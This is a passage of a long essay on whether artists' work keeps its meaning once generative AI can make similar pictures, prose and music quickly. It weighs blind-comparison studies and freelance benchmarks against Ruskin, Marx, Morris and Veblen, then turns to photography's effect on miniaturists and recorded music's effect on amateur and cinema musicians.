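# Does an artist's work keep its meaning when machines can make similar work faster?

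## What the question asks and what machines can now make

Generative AI is software that learns from many existing works and then produces new text, images, music or video on request. Since the early 2020s anyone with a web browser has been able to get a finished-looking picture or song from it within seconds, for little or no money, and many artists have asked how this affects the point of their own work. Writers on art and labour have argued since the 1850s about what machinery does to the people who make things, first over factory goods and later over photographs and recordings. The question concerns creative practice, the continuing activity of making art, including the learning, trying and revising, rather than any single finished piece. People also dispute whether machine output counts as art and who owns it, but settling both disputes would not settle whether it makes sense to spend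 ten years learning to draw.

A magazine might ask an illustrator for a picture of a night market in the rain. She spends an afternoon sketching, a full day drawing and a morning adding colour. The art director could have typed a paragraph into an image generator and had something usable in a minute, but the magazine pays her the agreed fee. Her picture is as good as it would have been ten years ago, and the two days of work went as they always had. She may still feel that something has been lost, and it is hard to say what.

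The question is hard partly because "value" can mean three things here. The first is the picture's price, which is what the magazine will pay. The second is its worth to an audience, which is what readers get from looking at it. The third is the meaning of the activity to the illustrator, which depends on whether she has good reason to find drawing worth doing apart from the pay. These often differ. A retired man's watercolours may not sell but may matter to him more than his career did, while a stock drawing of a handshake can sell for years even though it bored the person who drew it. Because the third sense depends on having good reason, someone can feel that her work has become pointless and be wrong, so a survey of discouraged artists would not settle the question.

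Product value is the worth of the finished work, whoever or whatever made it. Process value is the worth of the making to the person who does it. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, draws a similar line between the creativity of a work and the creative agency of the person behind it, and argues that generative AI separates the two, which used to occur together. Much of the reassurance offered about AI addresses only product value. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in the creative industries, argue that the skill of executing an idea is becoming a utility, like water or power, and that taste and intent will keep their commercial leverage. That may well be right about prices, but it offers little to an illustrator who enjoyed executing the work.

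### Three ways a machine can touch her work

In the story so far, the machine exists but nobody has used it, and the artist's materials, hours and fee are unchanged. If she has lost anything, it must be because of a new fact about her situation, for instance that her picture no longer had to come from a skilled person. This is usually called replaceability, meaning that if she did not do the work, something or someone else would do it about as well.

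If the art director uses the one-minute picture and never calls her, she loses the fee and the readers. She probably also loses the two days of drawing, since she would not have drawn a night market unprompted. Lost commissions are the easiest harm to see, but they combine lost income with a lost occasion to draw, and they cannot affect a hobbyist, who has no commissions to lose.

Or the magazine hires her on condition that she start from a generated image and correct it. Her fee and readership might stay the same, but the work now takes only an afternoon, which she spends choosing and repairing instead of inventing and drawing. She might also decide to use the machine herself because it does the parts she dislikes.

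Arguments about AI and art often confuse these situations. Illustrators may lose commissions while weekend painters remain content, so the experience of one group is not evidence about the other.

### The argument for loss

Most pessimistic arguments on this subject share a form:

1. Creative practice is meaningful because of X.
2. Cheap machine substitutes remove X.
3. So creative practice loses its meaning.

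A machine substitute is machine output that a buyer or audience would accept in place of a human work of the same kind. The rest depends on what goes in for X, and writers have proposed quite different things:

- pleasure in the work, and control over how it goes;
- uniqueness, the sense that the work exists once and came from one place;
- achievement, a worthwhile result that she reached by her own difficult and competent effort;
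- the making itself, whatever comes of it;
- being needed, so that something would be missing if she stopped;
- an audience that attends to the work as hers;
- a living, which buys the time to practise.

This form of argument has weak points whatever X is. If X is one source of meaning among several, the conclusion shrinks to "creative practice loses some of its meaning", which is a much milder claim and probably harder to deny. X also has to mean the same thing in both premises, and its meaning easily shifts. If X is skill, for example, the first premise sounds true when skill means being able to draw well, and the second sounds true when it means being able to charge for drawing. A machine that drives down the price of drawing leaves an artist as able to draw as before. Finally, the second premise has to be judged for a particular artist and a particular machine, because whether a substitute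 removes X depends on which of the three situations the artist is in and how good the substitute is.

### Pictures, prose and music in blind comparisons

Researchers have mostly studied how good machine-made substitutes are by hiding who made each work and asking people to guess the maker or choose between works.

The largest test of whether people can tell AI pictures from human ones comes from a blog, Astral Codex Ten, which posted 50 images in late 2024. Twenty-four were well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panels to recent digital illustration, and 26 came from image generators. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median respondent got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made, and even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an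 AI-made favourite. People who make AI art had submitted the AI pictures after discarding the failures, so the test is a fair guide to what a patient art director could get but a poor guide to what a random prompt yields. The generators have improved since.

Open design briefs seem harder for machines. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs. Each brief gave the subject and purpose but left the look open. Six commercial image models each made one design per brief, and an AI judge scored each design and the original prize-winner separately, without knowing the source. Only one model, ArtArk, had a higher average overall score than the prize-winners, and all six scored lower on creative originality. I trust the originality result more than ArtArk's win, because ArtArk shares its name with the account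 that hosts the benchmark's code. The study also used no human judges.

Advertising is closer to the illustrator's trade. In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) compared pictures from seven image models with human-made marketing images. The study used over 250,000 human ratings, according to TUM, Hartmann's university in Munich, and found that AI images can surpass human ones in quality and realism. Advertisers also judge images by clicks, and *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion ad impressions on one display platform, found that ads with AI-generated images drew more clicks, but only when the images did not look like AI.

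Whether readers prefer human or AI prose depends on who they are and how the model is set up. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models and writers from leading American graduate programmes produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were AI-generated, and made 10,920 judgments. When the models had only instructions and examples, the 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the 516 general readers leaned towards the AI on quality. After the researchers fine-tuned one model by training it further on one author's complete works at a time, the experts preferred the AI passage on quality about 58% of the time and the general readers about 70%. The experts had written the human passages, though none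 judged their own. The AI's median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3% of what such writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript, not counting the labour of turning raw output into a book.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes the same split in other studies, where lay readers often prefer AI texts and expert judges favour human ones. This partly supports and partly weakens the illustrator's argument. Her peers may still see what she can do, but most people who look at magazine pictures are not her peers.

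Music is the medium where people's guesses about whether a work is AI-made come closest to chance. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that users of Suno, a service that generates songs from text, had shared online with songs by independent artists. The 308 listeners picked out the AI song 53% of the time when the pairs were random, no better than chance, and 66% of the time when the two songs resembled each other. Listeners with long experience of playing an instrument did better. In a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries by the streaming service Deezer (2025), 97% failed to tell two AI songs and one human song apart, though Terrence O'Brien of *The Verge* pointed out that a listener who got two of the three right still counted as failing.

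Listeners who can't identify AI music may still get something different from it than from human music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) played 152 people four short instrumentals, two by Suno and two by a human producer working from the same prompts. Preferences favoured the AI music by 51% to 43%, but 59% of the judgments named the human piece as better at conveying the intended mood, against 34% for the AI. Four clips is a very small sample, and the human ones came from the wellness-music company where Ray Chaudhuri works.

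### Paid work

A commission requires more than a picture that passes a blind test, because it comes with a brief, reference files and a client who can refuse the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps unattended, on 240 real freelance projects. These included product design, animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, not far from the illustrator's two days, and cost $200. The agents received the original brief and input files for each project. Three human evaluators compared each result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

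In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in an index that mixes design and audio with architecture and data work. Agents handed in corrupted files, or eight seconds of video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly creative jobs, such as sound effects for a retro game, advertisements and logos. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its immediate predecessor and about 21% for the strongest rivals in the table. The best score had risen roughly sixteenfold in thirteen months, but humans still did better on most projects. The index doesn't measure illustration alone, though the early successes suggest that simple image jobs were among the first that agents could do.

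### Arts that the machines reach less

The index leaves out work that requires someone to be physically present, such as local photography, and work that depends on dealing with a client or a team. These are also roughly the areas where artists are safest for now. Cao notes that generative AI has affected screenwriting and music more than choreography and comedy, which depend more on a live performer and a particular room. David Bowie expected something similar in 2002, before this software existed. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* cites his prediction that music would become like running water, and that touring would be "the only unique situation that's going to be left".

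Potters, weavers and oil painters have a different protection, because their buyers want a physical object and an image generator only produces a file. Potters lose the clients who only need a picture of a pot, but those were never most of their customers. How long this protection lasts depends on progress in robotics. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. That is a large gain between consecutive models, though the benchmark is still far from throwing a bowl on a wheel.

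## Pleasure and control in the work: Ruskin, Marx and Morris

A machine that could throw a good bowl would be bad for some potters and matter little to others. The nineteenth-century English art critic John Ruskin, Karl Marx, and the designer and socialist William Morris, who took much from Ruskin, all thought that industry did its worst harm to people's working lives. They would have asked less about the bowl than about the potter's day: who decides what she makes, how fast she has to work, and whether she would do any of it without the wage. In their version of the argument for loss, workers lose pleasure in the work and control over how it is done.

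### Ruskin's masons and bead-makers

In *The Nature of Gothic* (1853), Ruskin defended the rough carving on medieval cathedrals, which his educated readers tended to smile at. He argued that the carving is rough because the master builders let ordinary masons invent some of it. A man can learn to cut a straight line, or to copy any number of given shapes, quickly and with perfect precision, but when asked to think of a better shape, he hesitates and will probably get it wrong. Ruskin thought the man was better off for it, even if the carving was worse, because until then he had been only "an animated tool".

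Ruskin's argument rests partly on the claim that exact work uses up the whole mind, so a glass-cutter who is thinking about his edges can't be thinking about his design. This is too strong, since a practised illustrator draws a clean line without thinking about it, and Ruskin himself admitted that Leonardo and Turner finished their work with great care. But it fits beginners and anyone working to a tolerance that someone else checks. Ruskin also claimed that the chance to think while working matters more than the quality of the result, even for people who think badly. He believed the lack of that chance explained the political unrest of his time. In his view, workers were angry less from hunger than because they had "no pleasure in the work by which they make their bread", and so they looked to wealth as the only pleasure left.

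The control Ruskin wanted for workers was far short of independence. He thought obeying another person was often the best kind of liberty. He believed Greek masters gave their workmen only balls, ridges and symmetrical leaves, which anyone could cut perfectly by rule. The Gothic mason also answered to a master, but could use his own will within limits. An illustrator hired to draw a night market in the rain is in roughly the mason's position, since the art director picks the subject and the illustrator decides nearly everything else.

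Ruskin wanted buyers to protect this kind of work, and he gave them three rules:

1. Never encourage the making of unnecessary things that take no invention to make.
2. Never demand an exact finish for its own sake, only for some practical or noble purpose.
3. Never encourage copying, except to keep a record of great works.

Ruskin's example for the first rule is glass beads. Some workers draw the glass into rods, others chop the rods into pieces by hand, and others round the pieces in a furnace. The choppers sit all day with trembling hands, the beads falling "like hail". Ruskin's later editors thought he was describing the glassworks at Murano, near Venice. Ruskin told young ladies who bought beads that they were taking part in a slave trade, and a crueller one than the trade Britain was trying to suppress. That comparison is indefensible, because nobody owned the bead-choppers or could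 sell their children, but his complaint about the job doesn't depend on it. He thought that making glass cups, by contrast, could involve real invention, and that someone who paid for the invention in a cup did good.

The choppers in the bead example work by hand, and their work is bad because it leaves them nothing to decide. By the reasoning of the first rule, a fully automatic bead machine would be an improvement, since nobody would have to sit at the bench. The same reasoning applies to an illustrator who is bored by drawing stock pictures of handshakes. If an image generator takes over those drawings, she loses a wage, which may be serious, but not work that meant anything to her.

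Ruskin also thought that buyers could judge a workman's freedom from the object. He took matching capitals in a building as a sign that the masons were slaves to a pattern, and capitals that all differed as a sign that they were free. This inference fails for image generators, which can produce varied and convincingly rough pictures without a workman. A buyer who wanted to follow Ruskin's rules now would have to find out how a picture was made.

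### Separating the idea from the making

Ruskin argued against separating design from manual work, which he wrote fills society with "morbid thinkers, and miserable workers". He imagined a reader proposing that a workman who can design beautiful glass be given a studio while common workmen blow the glass, so that the buyer gets both good design and good finish. Ruskin answered that one person's hands can't carry out another's thoughts, except in large work that a designer can set out by line and rule. He also denied that manual work degrades anyone who is thinking while doing it.

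Generative AI lets anyone follow that reader's plan, with software in place of the common workmen. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) reviews how the press and technology companies have presented it. The researchers ran 18 queries on Google and Bing and collected 188 articles from 19 outlets that covered the subject regularly, plus 19 product descriptions. They found that this material favoured the concept over its execution, the finished artifact over the process, automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration, and skills that anyone can pick up quickly over skills that take years. *Cosmopolitan*, for instance, boasted in 2022 that its AI-generated cover had taken 20 seconds to make. Most of the views came from journalists and technology companies, and the artists included tended to disagree with them. Half of the queries were for innovations, products or companies, which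 probably brought in promotional coverage, so the review is better evidence of what the industry promises than of what the public believes.

The promise suits the person with the idea. Someone who types a paragraph and accepts the resulting picture is in the position of Ruskin's gentleman in the studio, who thinks and never touches the glass. Someone who repairs generated pictures all day is left with what Ruskin called "patience and sandpaper". Ruskin expected this division between thinking and manual work to leave both people worse off.

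He also expected the glass to be worse, and later evidence partly contradicts this. He thought the whole difference between great and common art was often whether the maker was inventing or following orders. In the blind comparisons, many people noticed no such difference or preferred the machine's work, although most of those tests used competent rather than great work. His claim about the people doing the work doesn't depend on the result looking worse.

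### Marx and the illustrator who corrects drafts

Ruskin was content for a workman to have a master. Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, thought the trouble began there, because under wage labour the work and its product belong to somebody else. He called the result alienation, and argued that it separates workers from what they make, from the activity of making it, from their own human powers and from other people. He was writing about factory workers, but his account could also apply to the illustrator if the magazine now sends her twenty generated pictures a day, with notes, and she fixes the fingers, the shop signs and the reflections in the puddles.

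Marx argues that workers put their lives into products that belong to an employer, and that they become cheaper the more they produce. The illustrator hands over her corrected files, but she also used to hand over her drawings, so selling the picture is not new. It would be new if the magazine's supplier used her corrections to train the next generator. Each good repair would then help make repairers unnecessary, and Marx's description of the product as "a power on its own confronting him" would be almost literally true.

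As for the activity, Marx thought you could recognise alienated work by the fact that people feel at home only when they are not doing it, and shun it "like the plague" once nothing compels them. This suggests a rough test of whether an illustrator would do any of her work unpaid. Plenty of illustrators draw on holiday, but it is hard to imagine one choosing to correct the lettering on someone else's generated shop signs.

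In a less familiar argument about human powers, Marx wrote that animals build nests and dams but make only what they or their young immediately need. People also make things when they need nothing, and they plan what they make and shape it by "the laws of beauty". Alienated labour turns this capacity into a way of paying for food. The illustrator already took commissions partly for the money, but they also let her plan a picture and see whether the plan worked. When she corrects drafts, the planning is already done, and she uses her judgement to catch mistakes.

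The illustrator's separation from other people follows from the other separations. If the product and the working day don't belong to her, they must belong to someone else, whose interests may conflict with hers. The art director who used to talk over a sketch with her may now send a queue of files and count how many come back. Other illustrators, who might have been colleagues, become rivals who compete with her on the price of corrections.

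Image generators mainly harm the illustrator's work itself and her use of her powers. Her separation from the picture and her awkward relation with the client come from drawing for a living, and would remain without generators. It also follows that an illustrator who generates drafts for her own comic and corrects them at her own pace is not alienated in Marx's sense, though she may still find the work dull, which was Ruskin's worry.

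A corrector who likes her job is a harder case. Marx described alienated workers both as unhappy and as doing work that belongs to another, but she may fit only the second description. If her contentment shows that she isn't alienated, Marx has no complaint to make on behalf of people who are content because they have stopped expecting anything better. If her contentment is irrelevant, he has to say that she is wrong about her own working day. That can be a reasonable thing to say, because she might like the job for its quiet and steady pay while finding nothing worth doing in the correcting itself.

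Marx used composing music as an example of free work in *The Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, while arguing against Adam Smith. Smith had treated an hour of labour as a fixed sacrifice of the worker's ease, freedom and happiness. Marx agreed that slaves, serfs and wage workers had experienced labour this way. But he replied that a healthy person also needs work, and that overcoming obstacles is itself liberating when people have set the aim themselves. He did not think this made work fun, and he mocked the French socialist Charles Fourier for imagining labour as amusement. He wrote that composing is free and also "the most damned seriousness, the most intense exertion".

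Anyone who sells a music generator on the hours it saves is siding with Smith, because saving hours is a benefit only if they are a burden. They are a burden for a company that needs thirty seconds of background music, but a composer may want the hours of work as much as the finished piece. The *Grundrisse* does not, however, support the idea that directing machinery is unfree in itself. Marx thought that even industrial work could become free if workers used science to regulate natural forces instead of serving as one more force. A composer who sets her own aim and struggles with a generator until it produces what she wants could meet that description.

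### Morris's three hopes

William Morris wove, dyed, printed and designed wallpaper, so he knew more than Marx about what handwork is like. In *Hopes and Fears for Art*, he said that decoration should give people pleasure in the things they have to make and the things they have to use, and he referred his audience to Ruskin's chapter *The Nature of Gothic* for the argument. He later printed the chapter at his own Kelmscott Press. In his preface, he called it one of the century's few "necessary and inevitable utterances".

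In *Signs of Change* (1888), a collection of his lectures, Morris argues that work is worth doing when the worker can hope for rest, for a product and for pleasure in the work itself. He called work without these hopes slaves' work. The rest has to be long enough to enjoy and free of anxiety. The product has to be worth having to someone who is neither a fool nor an ascetic. The pleasure comes from using mind and body together, helped by memory and imagination, to make a thing that the maker feels will exist because he is working on it and wants it to.

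By this measure, if correcting drafts shrinks the illustrator's job from two days to an afternoon and her fee stays the same, she gains a good deal of rest and still has a usable product, but she gives up most of the pleasure. Morris would have approved of that trade-off for some kinds of work. In his 1886 lecture *The Aims of Art*, he tried to identify them by asking how a reasonable person would use machines if nobody could force him to work for another's profit.

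Such a person would grind his corn with a water mill, because he loses nothing he values and has time to smoke his pipe or carve the handle of his knife. He might weave plain cloth on a power-loom, because weaving it by hand is rather dull, but he would give up the little extra art that a handloom would have put into the cloth. He would not use a machine for ornament. If he wanted ornament badly enough, he would enjoy making it, and otherwise he would go without. Morris also distinguished the old kind of machine, an improved tool that works only while the worker thinks about what his hand is doing, from the modern kind, which the worker serves.

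An illustrator could sort her own tasks this way. Cleaning dust off a scan is like grinding corn. Laying in flat colour may be like weaving plain cloth, or she may enjoy it, and another illustrator could answer differently. Morris's distinction depends on what the worker enjoys, so only she can make it, and it helps her only if she has the power to decide which tasks to give to machines. Some artists have had that power. The 2025 review mentions Harold Cohen, who wrote software called Aaron that made drawings by itself, and Vera Molnár, who used automatic procedures to vary geometric shapes. Both automated part of their work for their own artistic reasons.

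Morris admired medieval craftsmen, but he raised an objection himself, that they were serfs, or guild members restricted by trade rules, and that their lords robbed them. He agreed, but replied that the lords robbed them from outside, by law and by violence, and didn't interfere with how they worked. A craftsman's time was worth so little that nobody minded if he wasted hours of it pleasing himself. Morris offered little evidence for this beyond the beauty of the things they made, but people mostly keep the beautiful things, so the surviving work may not be typical. His explanation is still plausible. Employers start to count minutes when minutes become valuable, and a generator that produces a picture in one minute lets every client compare that time with the illustrator's two days.

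### When a machine elsewhere does harm

On this view, the illustrator loses nothing if the art director leaves the generator unused, and neither does the retired man who paints watercolours. The artist who corrects the generator's drafts loses a great deal. So does one who still draws but has to finish in half a day to match the machine's price, even though she makes her picture without any software.

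This reassurance is incomplete. Part of the pleasure Morris described is the feeling that a thing will exist because you are making it, and an illustrator who knows she is replaceable may feel that less. How much less depends on how much being needed matters to her, and Ruskin, Marx and Morris had little occasion to separate being needed from the pleasure of the work.

Morris did see that a machine could ruin a craftsman who lived far away from it. In his example, an Indian or Javanese weaver works at his leisure for a few hours a day, covering a piece of cloth with strange and beautiful patterns. Then someone starts a steam engine in Manchester. The weaver loses his customers to the cheap cloth, and if he doesn't starve he ends up in a factory, where his presence lowers the wages of the workers in Manchester. His work stays as free as it had ever been until he closes his workshop. So makers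 are safe from a distant machine only if they don't need to sell their work or their buyers don't switch.

This is why some writers blame the market rather than the software. In *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, an article for the Ethics Centre, Dean (2023) divides artists into amateurs, who work for love; professionals, who work to other people's briefs; and a few "purists", who can sell whatever they want to make. He argues that AI threatens mainly the professionals, and that capitalism had already alienated them by making their art a means to a commercial end. He proposes spending the wealth that AI creates on things like a basic income, so that artists no longer have to sell their work.

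Dean is right that a secure income would have saved the Javanese weaver, but he is too quick to treat working to a brief as alienation. Ruskin's mason worked to a brief, and so did the illustrator. She would not have thought of drawing a night market, but she enjoyed it when someone asked her to. If an income replaced her fee, she could draw whatever she liked, but she might miss being asked. Jobs can also be ruined without a profit motive. A charity or a public health office that needed two hundred posters by Friday could set her to correcting drafts as readily as a magazine could.

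### Veblen's spoon and the price of handwork

The American economist Thorstein Veblen suspected that lovers of handicraft mostly enjoyed the expense. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he compares a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth ten or twenty dollars, with a machine-made aluminium one that is worth ten or twenty cents and works at least as well. The owner of the silver spoon will say that it is beautiful, but Veblen guessed that her enjoyment would drop at once by 80 or 90 per cent if she learned it was an imitation that only a trained eye could detect, although the spoon would look exactly the same. He also pointed out that well-bred people had begun to find candlelight soft and flattering at dinner only after candles stopped being the cheapest light.

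Handmade things therefore sell on their small irregularities, which show that somebody spent costly labour on them. With too many irregularities a thing would look badly made, and with too few it would look machine-made, and either would suggest that it was cheap. Veblen named Ruskin and Morris as the spokesmen of this "exaltation of the defective", and gave Morris's Kelmscott Press as the clearest example. Its books had obsolete spelling, heavy black-letter type and limp vellum covers tied with thongs. They cost more than ordinary books and were harder to read, and the limited editions ensured that few people could own one.

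Veblen's charge that Ruskin loved defects is mostly unfair. Ruskin accepted rough work where it was the only way to get a workman's own thought, and he told his readers to take a graceful finish from anyone who could give it easily. But he also said that no good work can ever be perfect, which gives the charge some support. Veblen's spoon test is also ambiguous. When the owner finds out that her spoon is an imitation, she learns both that it was cheap and that no silversmith made it, and either could disappoint her. To separate the two, you would need a machine-made spoon that cost as much as the silver one.

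Veblen was explaining why people buy handmade things, while Ruskin and Morris were mainly concerned with the people who make them. Even if a man buys a carved chair to impress his neighbours, the carver may have enjoyed making it. Veblen said that he was judging only the economic side of their teaching, and he acknowledged that skilled work is pleasing to look at for its own sake.

He does weaken Ruskin's remedy, which relied on buyers to demand work that leaves the worker free. If buyers mostly want work that looks freely made, a manufacturer can pay people to add irregularities to order, and someone who dents spoons to a pattern is as much a tool as someone who polishes the dents out. An image generator can now add wobbly lines and visible brushwork at no extra cost.

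Handwork is expensive because it takes many hours of paid labour. Ruskin asked the public to give up goods that were cheap only because making them degraded workers. This was harder for households that could afford only factory cloth. Morris admitted that careful work would always cost more, but he argued that society wasted enormous amounts of labour on luxuries for the rich, shoddy goods for the poor and the business of selling both. He thought that if people stopped this waste and let machines do the dull jobs, they would have time to make fewer things and make them well. He believed this required a revolution, which he expected fairly soon. Without one, the pleasant work went into expensive objects like the Kelmscott books.

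The objection is weaker for pictures than it was for cloth, because people need cloth to keep warm. A magazine that hires an illustrator spends more money, but its readers lose nothing they need. But parish newsletters and corner shops also use generated pictures, and they could never have afforded two days of an illustrator's time. Asking them to go without would protect very little work for illustrators. An amateur avoids the problem because she draws for her own pleasure in her own time.

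In *When the revolution comes, tell them it was craft*, Kruger (2026), who used to make ceramics, describes picking up a handmade jug and knowing how the potter held the clay to pull the spout, and that the potter's fingers once lay along the handle where the user's fingers are now. Following Walter Benjamin, a German critic of the 1930s, Kruger argues that nobody can mechanise or commodify this meeting between maker and user, and that craft therefore offers ordinary people a way to resist the technology companies.

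The meeting is real enough for someone who has thrown pots. The claim about commodities is harder to accept, because the jugs photographed for the essay come from a shop's product page, and their being handmade is part of what the shop is selling. The shop doesn't take away the potter's time at the wheel, which is over before anyone buys the jug. That time stays a pleasure as long as the jugs sell for enough that the potter can work at a reasonable speed. Kruger can feel where the potter's fingers went, but can't tell from the jug how many others the potter had to make that morning.

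## Photographs, recordings and the loss of the unique work

Worried illustrators are often told that people said the same about the camera, and painters carried on painting. Whether that reply is right depends partly on what the pessimists predicted and what happened to the people they had in mind. The French poet Charles Baudelaire wrote about photography, the American bandleader John Philip Sousa about recorded music, and Walter Benjamin, the critic whose ideas Kruger applied to the handmade jug, about photographs and film.

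### Baudelaire's fear for painting

Baudelaire attacked photography in the "Salon of 1859", a long review of the official art exhibition in Paris. He thought the French public had come to believe that art was the exact copying of nature, and would therefore see a machine for copying nature as the perfect artist. Baudelaire joked bitterly that a vengeful God had heard the public's prayers and sent Louis Daguerre, the inventor of an early photographic process, as his messiah. He described photographers as failed painters who lacked talent or were too lazy to finish their studies.

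He expected painters to give in to this taste and paint what they saw instead of what they dreamed. Dreaming is a happiness, he wrote, and he doubted that the painter of his day still knew it. He also thought viewers would lose the ability to feel anything imaginative if they spent their time looking at exact copies.

Baudelaire wanted photography to serve the arts and sciences humbly, as printing and shorthand serve literature. It could fill a tourist's album, enlarge tiny animals for the naturalist, help the astronomer, and preserve a record of crumbling ruins and manuscripts. But he wanted to keep it away from the imagination, and from anything whose value comes from the soul a person has put into it.

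Painting didn't go the way he feared. Many of the best painters of the century, including Delacroix, Manet, Degas and Cézanne, used photographs, and over the next fifty years ambitious painters moved further from exact copying, until some of them gave up recognisable subjects. The timing fits the idea that the camera caused this change, but Japanese prints and a new kind of art dealer arrived in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the camera.

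His guess about the public has held up a little better. In 1918 a critic complained in *Modern Miniatures* that the public "measures pictorial art by the photographic standard" and preferred portraits with the obvious realism of a photograph. One critic's complaint is weak evidence, but many people still praise a painting by saying it looks like a photo.

In August 1846, thirteen years before Baudelaire, a critic in the London weekly The Spectator made a calmer forecast. The critic wrote that photography would never replace portrait painting "of the highest class", but that for ordinary purposes a daguerreotype, a photograph on a silvered plate, was better than the bad painted portrait the same money would buy. This was roughly right, and it was very bad news for painters of ordinary portraits.

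### What happened to the miniaturists

A portrait miniature is a small painting, usually in watercolour on vellum or ivory, made to be carried in a pocket or worn in a locket. People used miniatures much as they later used photographs, to remember a husband at sea or to inspect a possible bride. The trade was large. According to the Royal Academy Chronicle's *Gender and the "Present State of … Public Taste"*, about 144 of the 940 works in the Academy's 1812 exhibition in London were miniatures. In 1830 there were more than 300. *The English Miniature* (Quennell, 1982) gives a figure of over 200, by some thirty artists, for the exhibition in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. By 1870 the number had fallen to 33.

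The fall from 300 to 200 came before anyone could buy a photograph, although the counts come from different people and may not be exactly comparable. Gisèle Freund, a photographer who wrote a social history of the medium, thought the decline in France had also begun before photography. Her chapter, reprinted in The Charnel-House's *The golden age of bourgeois portraiture before the rise of photography* (2015), describes the physiognotrace, a device that the engraver Gilles-Louis Chrétien built in 1786. In one short sitting, the operator followed the sitter's profile through an eyepiece while a linked stylus drew the outline on paper, ready for engraving. Some miniaturists and engravers took up the device because they had already lost their customers to it. Freund thought the portraits flat and frozen, but the middle-class buyers who wanted a cheap likeness didn't mind.

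Photography finished displacing miniature painters within a generation, as Freund's figures for Marseille show. Around 1850 the town had four or five miniaturists, and only two were well enough known to sell fifty portraits a year, which was just about enough to support a family. Within a few years nearly fifty photographers were working there, each making about 1,200 pictures a year and charging 15 francs apiece, a tenth of the price of a painted portrait. Five miniaturists making fifty portraits each would have produced 250 a year, while the photographers produced about 60,000. Most of the photographers' sitters must have been people who had never been able to afford a portrait.

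The photographers also earned much more than the best-known miniaturists, so a miniaturist who changed trades early could do well. But Lester writes in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* that many miniaturists had to make a living by tinting black-and-white photographs. That work is close to the illustrator's job of correcting generated drafts, since the camera had already made the portrait and the painter added colour to it.

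According to Benjamin's *A Short History of Photography* (1931), the painter David Octavius Hill photographed a large number of sitters in 1843 only to help him paint a huge group picture of a Scottish church assembly. The photographs made his name, and people forgot him as a painter.

In 1865 the museum that is now the V&A exhibited more than 3,000 miniatures in London. Its director wrote that the art had "suddenly collapsed before the cheap mechanical processes of photography", and hoped that the exhibition might revive it. The revival came about thirty years later, when enthusiasts founded a society of miniature painters in 1896. The society still exhibits around 700 works a year. According to Lester, a portrait by a leading member can cost nearly £2,000, and many pieces sell for a few hundred. Painters can still find the same concentration in making miniatures as they could in 1800, but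 the trade that once supplied people's portraits is gone.

### Sousa and the end of the amateur

Sousa, who wrote "The Stars and Stripes Forever", made a more precise forecast than Baudelaire's. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), he argued that Americans loved music because so many of them played it. He claimed that working people in the United States owned more pianos, violins, guitars, mandolins and banjos than the rest of the world put together, and that teaching them kept many teachers in work. A phonograph or player piano would give a family music without "the slow process of acquiring a technic". Sousa predicted that children would then stop practising, parents would stop buying the cheaper instruments, and teachers would run out of pupils, until only the machine and "the professional executant" were left.

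The article is funny, with a gramophone playing love songs in a canoe and a phonograph on a car leading soldiers into battle. Sousa also noticed that people at country dances talked to each other while the band rested, and that a machine doesn't need to rest.

Sousa acknowledged that he had money at stake. Record and piano-roll companies paid composers nothing for using their tunes, and Congress was considering a new copyright bill. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, notes that modern writers have often called him a hypocrite because his own band recorded a great deal. Columbia's first catalogue, in 1890, listed fifty cylinders by the Marine Band, which he then directed, according to Lost Magazine (2009). Neither his financial interest nor his recordings bear on whether he was right about the children.

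He was right about the piano. American factories made more than 350,000 pianos in 1909, and the trade collapsed during the 1920s as households bought phonographs and then radios. Americans now buy fewer than a tenth as many acoustic pianos a year, although the population has nearly quadrupled. But amateur playing didn't disappear. School bands spread from the 1920s, the guitar partly replaced the piano, and in Gallup surveys for the instrument trade in the 2000s, about half of American households had someone who played. There seems to be no continuous count since 1906, so a smaller share of people may play or sing at home now than did then. The kind of people who once sang because they had no other music probably do sing less.

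Sousa also wrote that he could not imagine a phonograph inspiring anybody to learn an instrument, but the jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself as a teenager in Iowa by playing along with records. Generations of guitarists learned the same way.

He wrongly assumed that people practised mainly to have music in the house. Some did, including many children whose parents insisted on it, and for them a record was a substitute. People who liked playing for its own sake could own a phonograph and still practise.

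### Cinema musicians

Professionals, whom Sousa had expected to survive, suffered the worst losses. In the mid-1920s about 22,000 musicians accompanied silent films in American cinemas, some as solo pianists and others in groups as large as a full orchestra. *The Jazz Singer*, which made talking pictures popular, came out in 1927. Within several years nearly all those jobs had gone, while the Hollywood studios hired only a few hundred players to record soundtracks. The Depression added to the losses, but the jobs didn't return when it ended.

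The American Federation of Musicians, a union, fought back in 1930 with a campaign that cost about half a million dollars. It ran newspaper advertisements showing a robot making music, warned readers against "canned music" (Sousa's phrase), and asked them to join a Music Defense League, but the public kept buying tickets for talking pictures.

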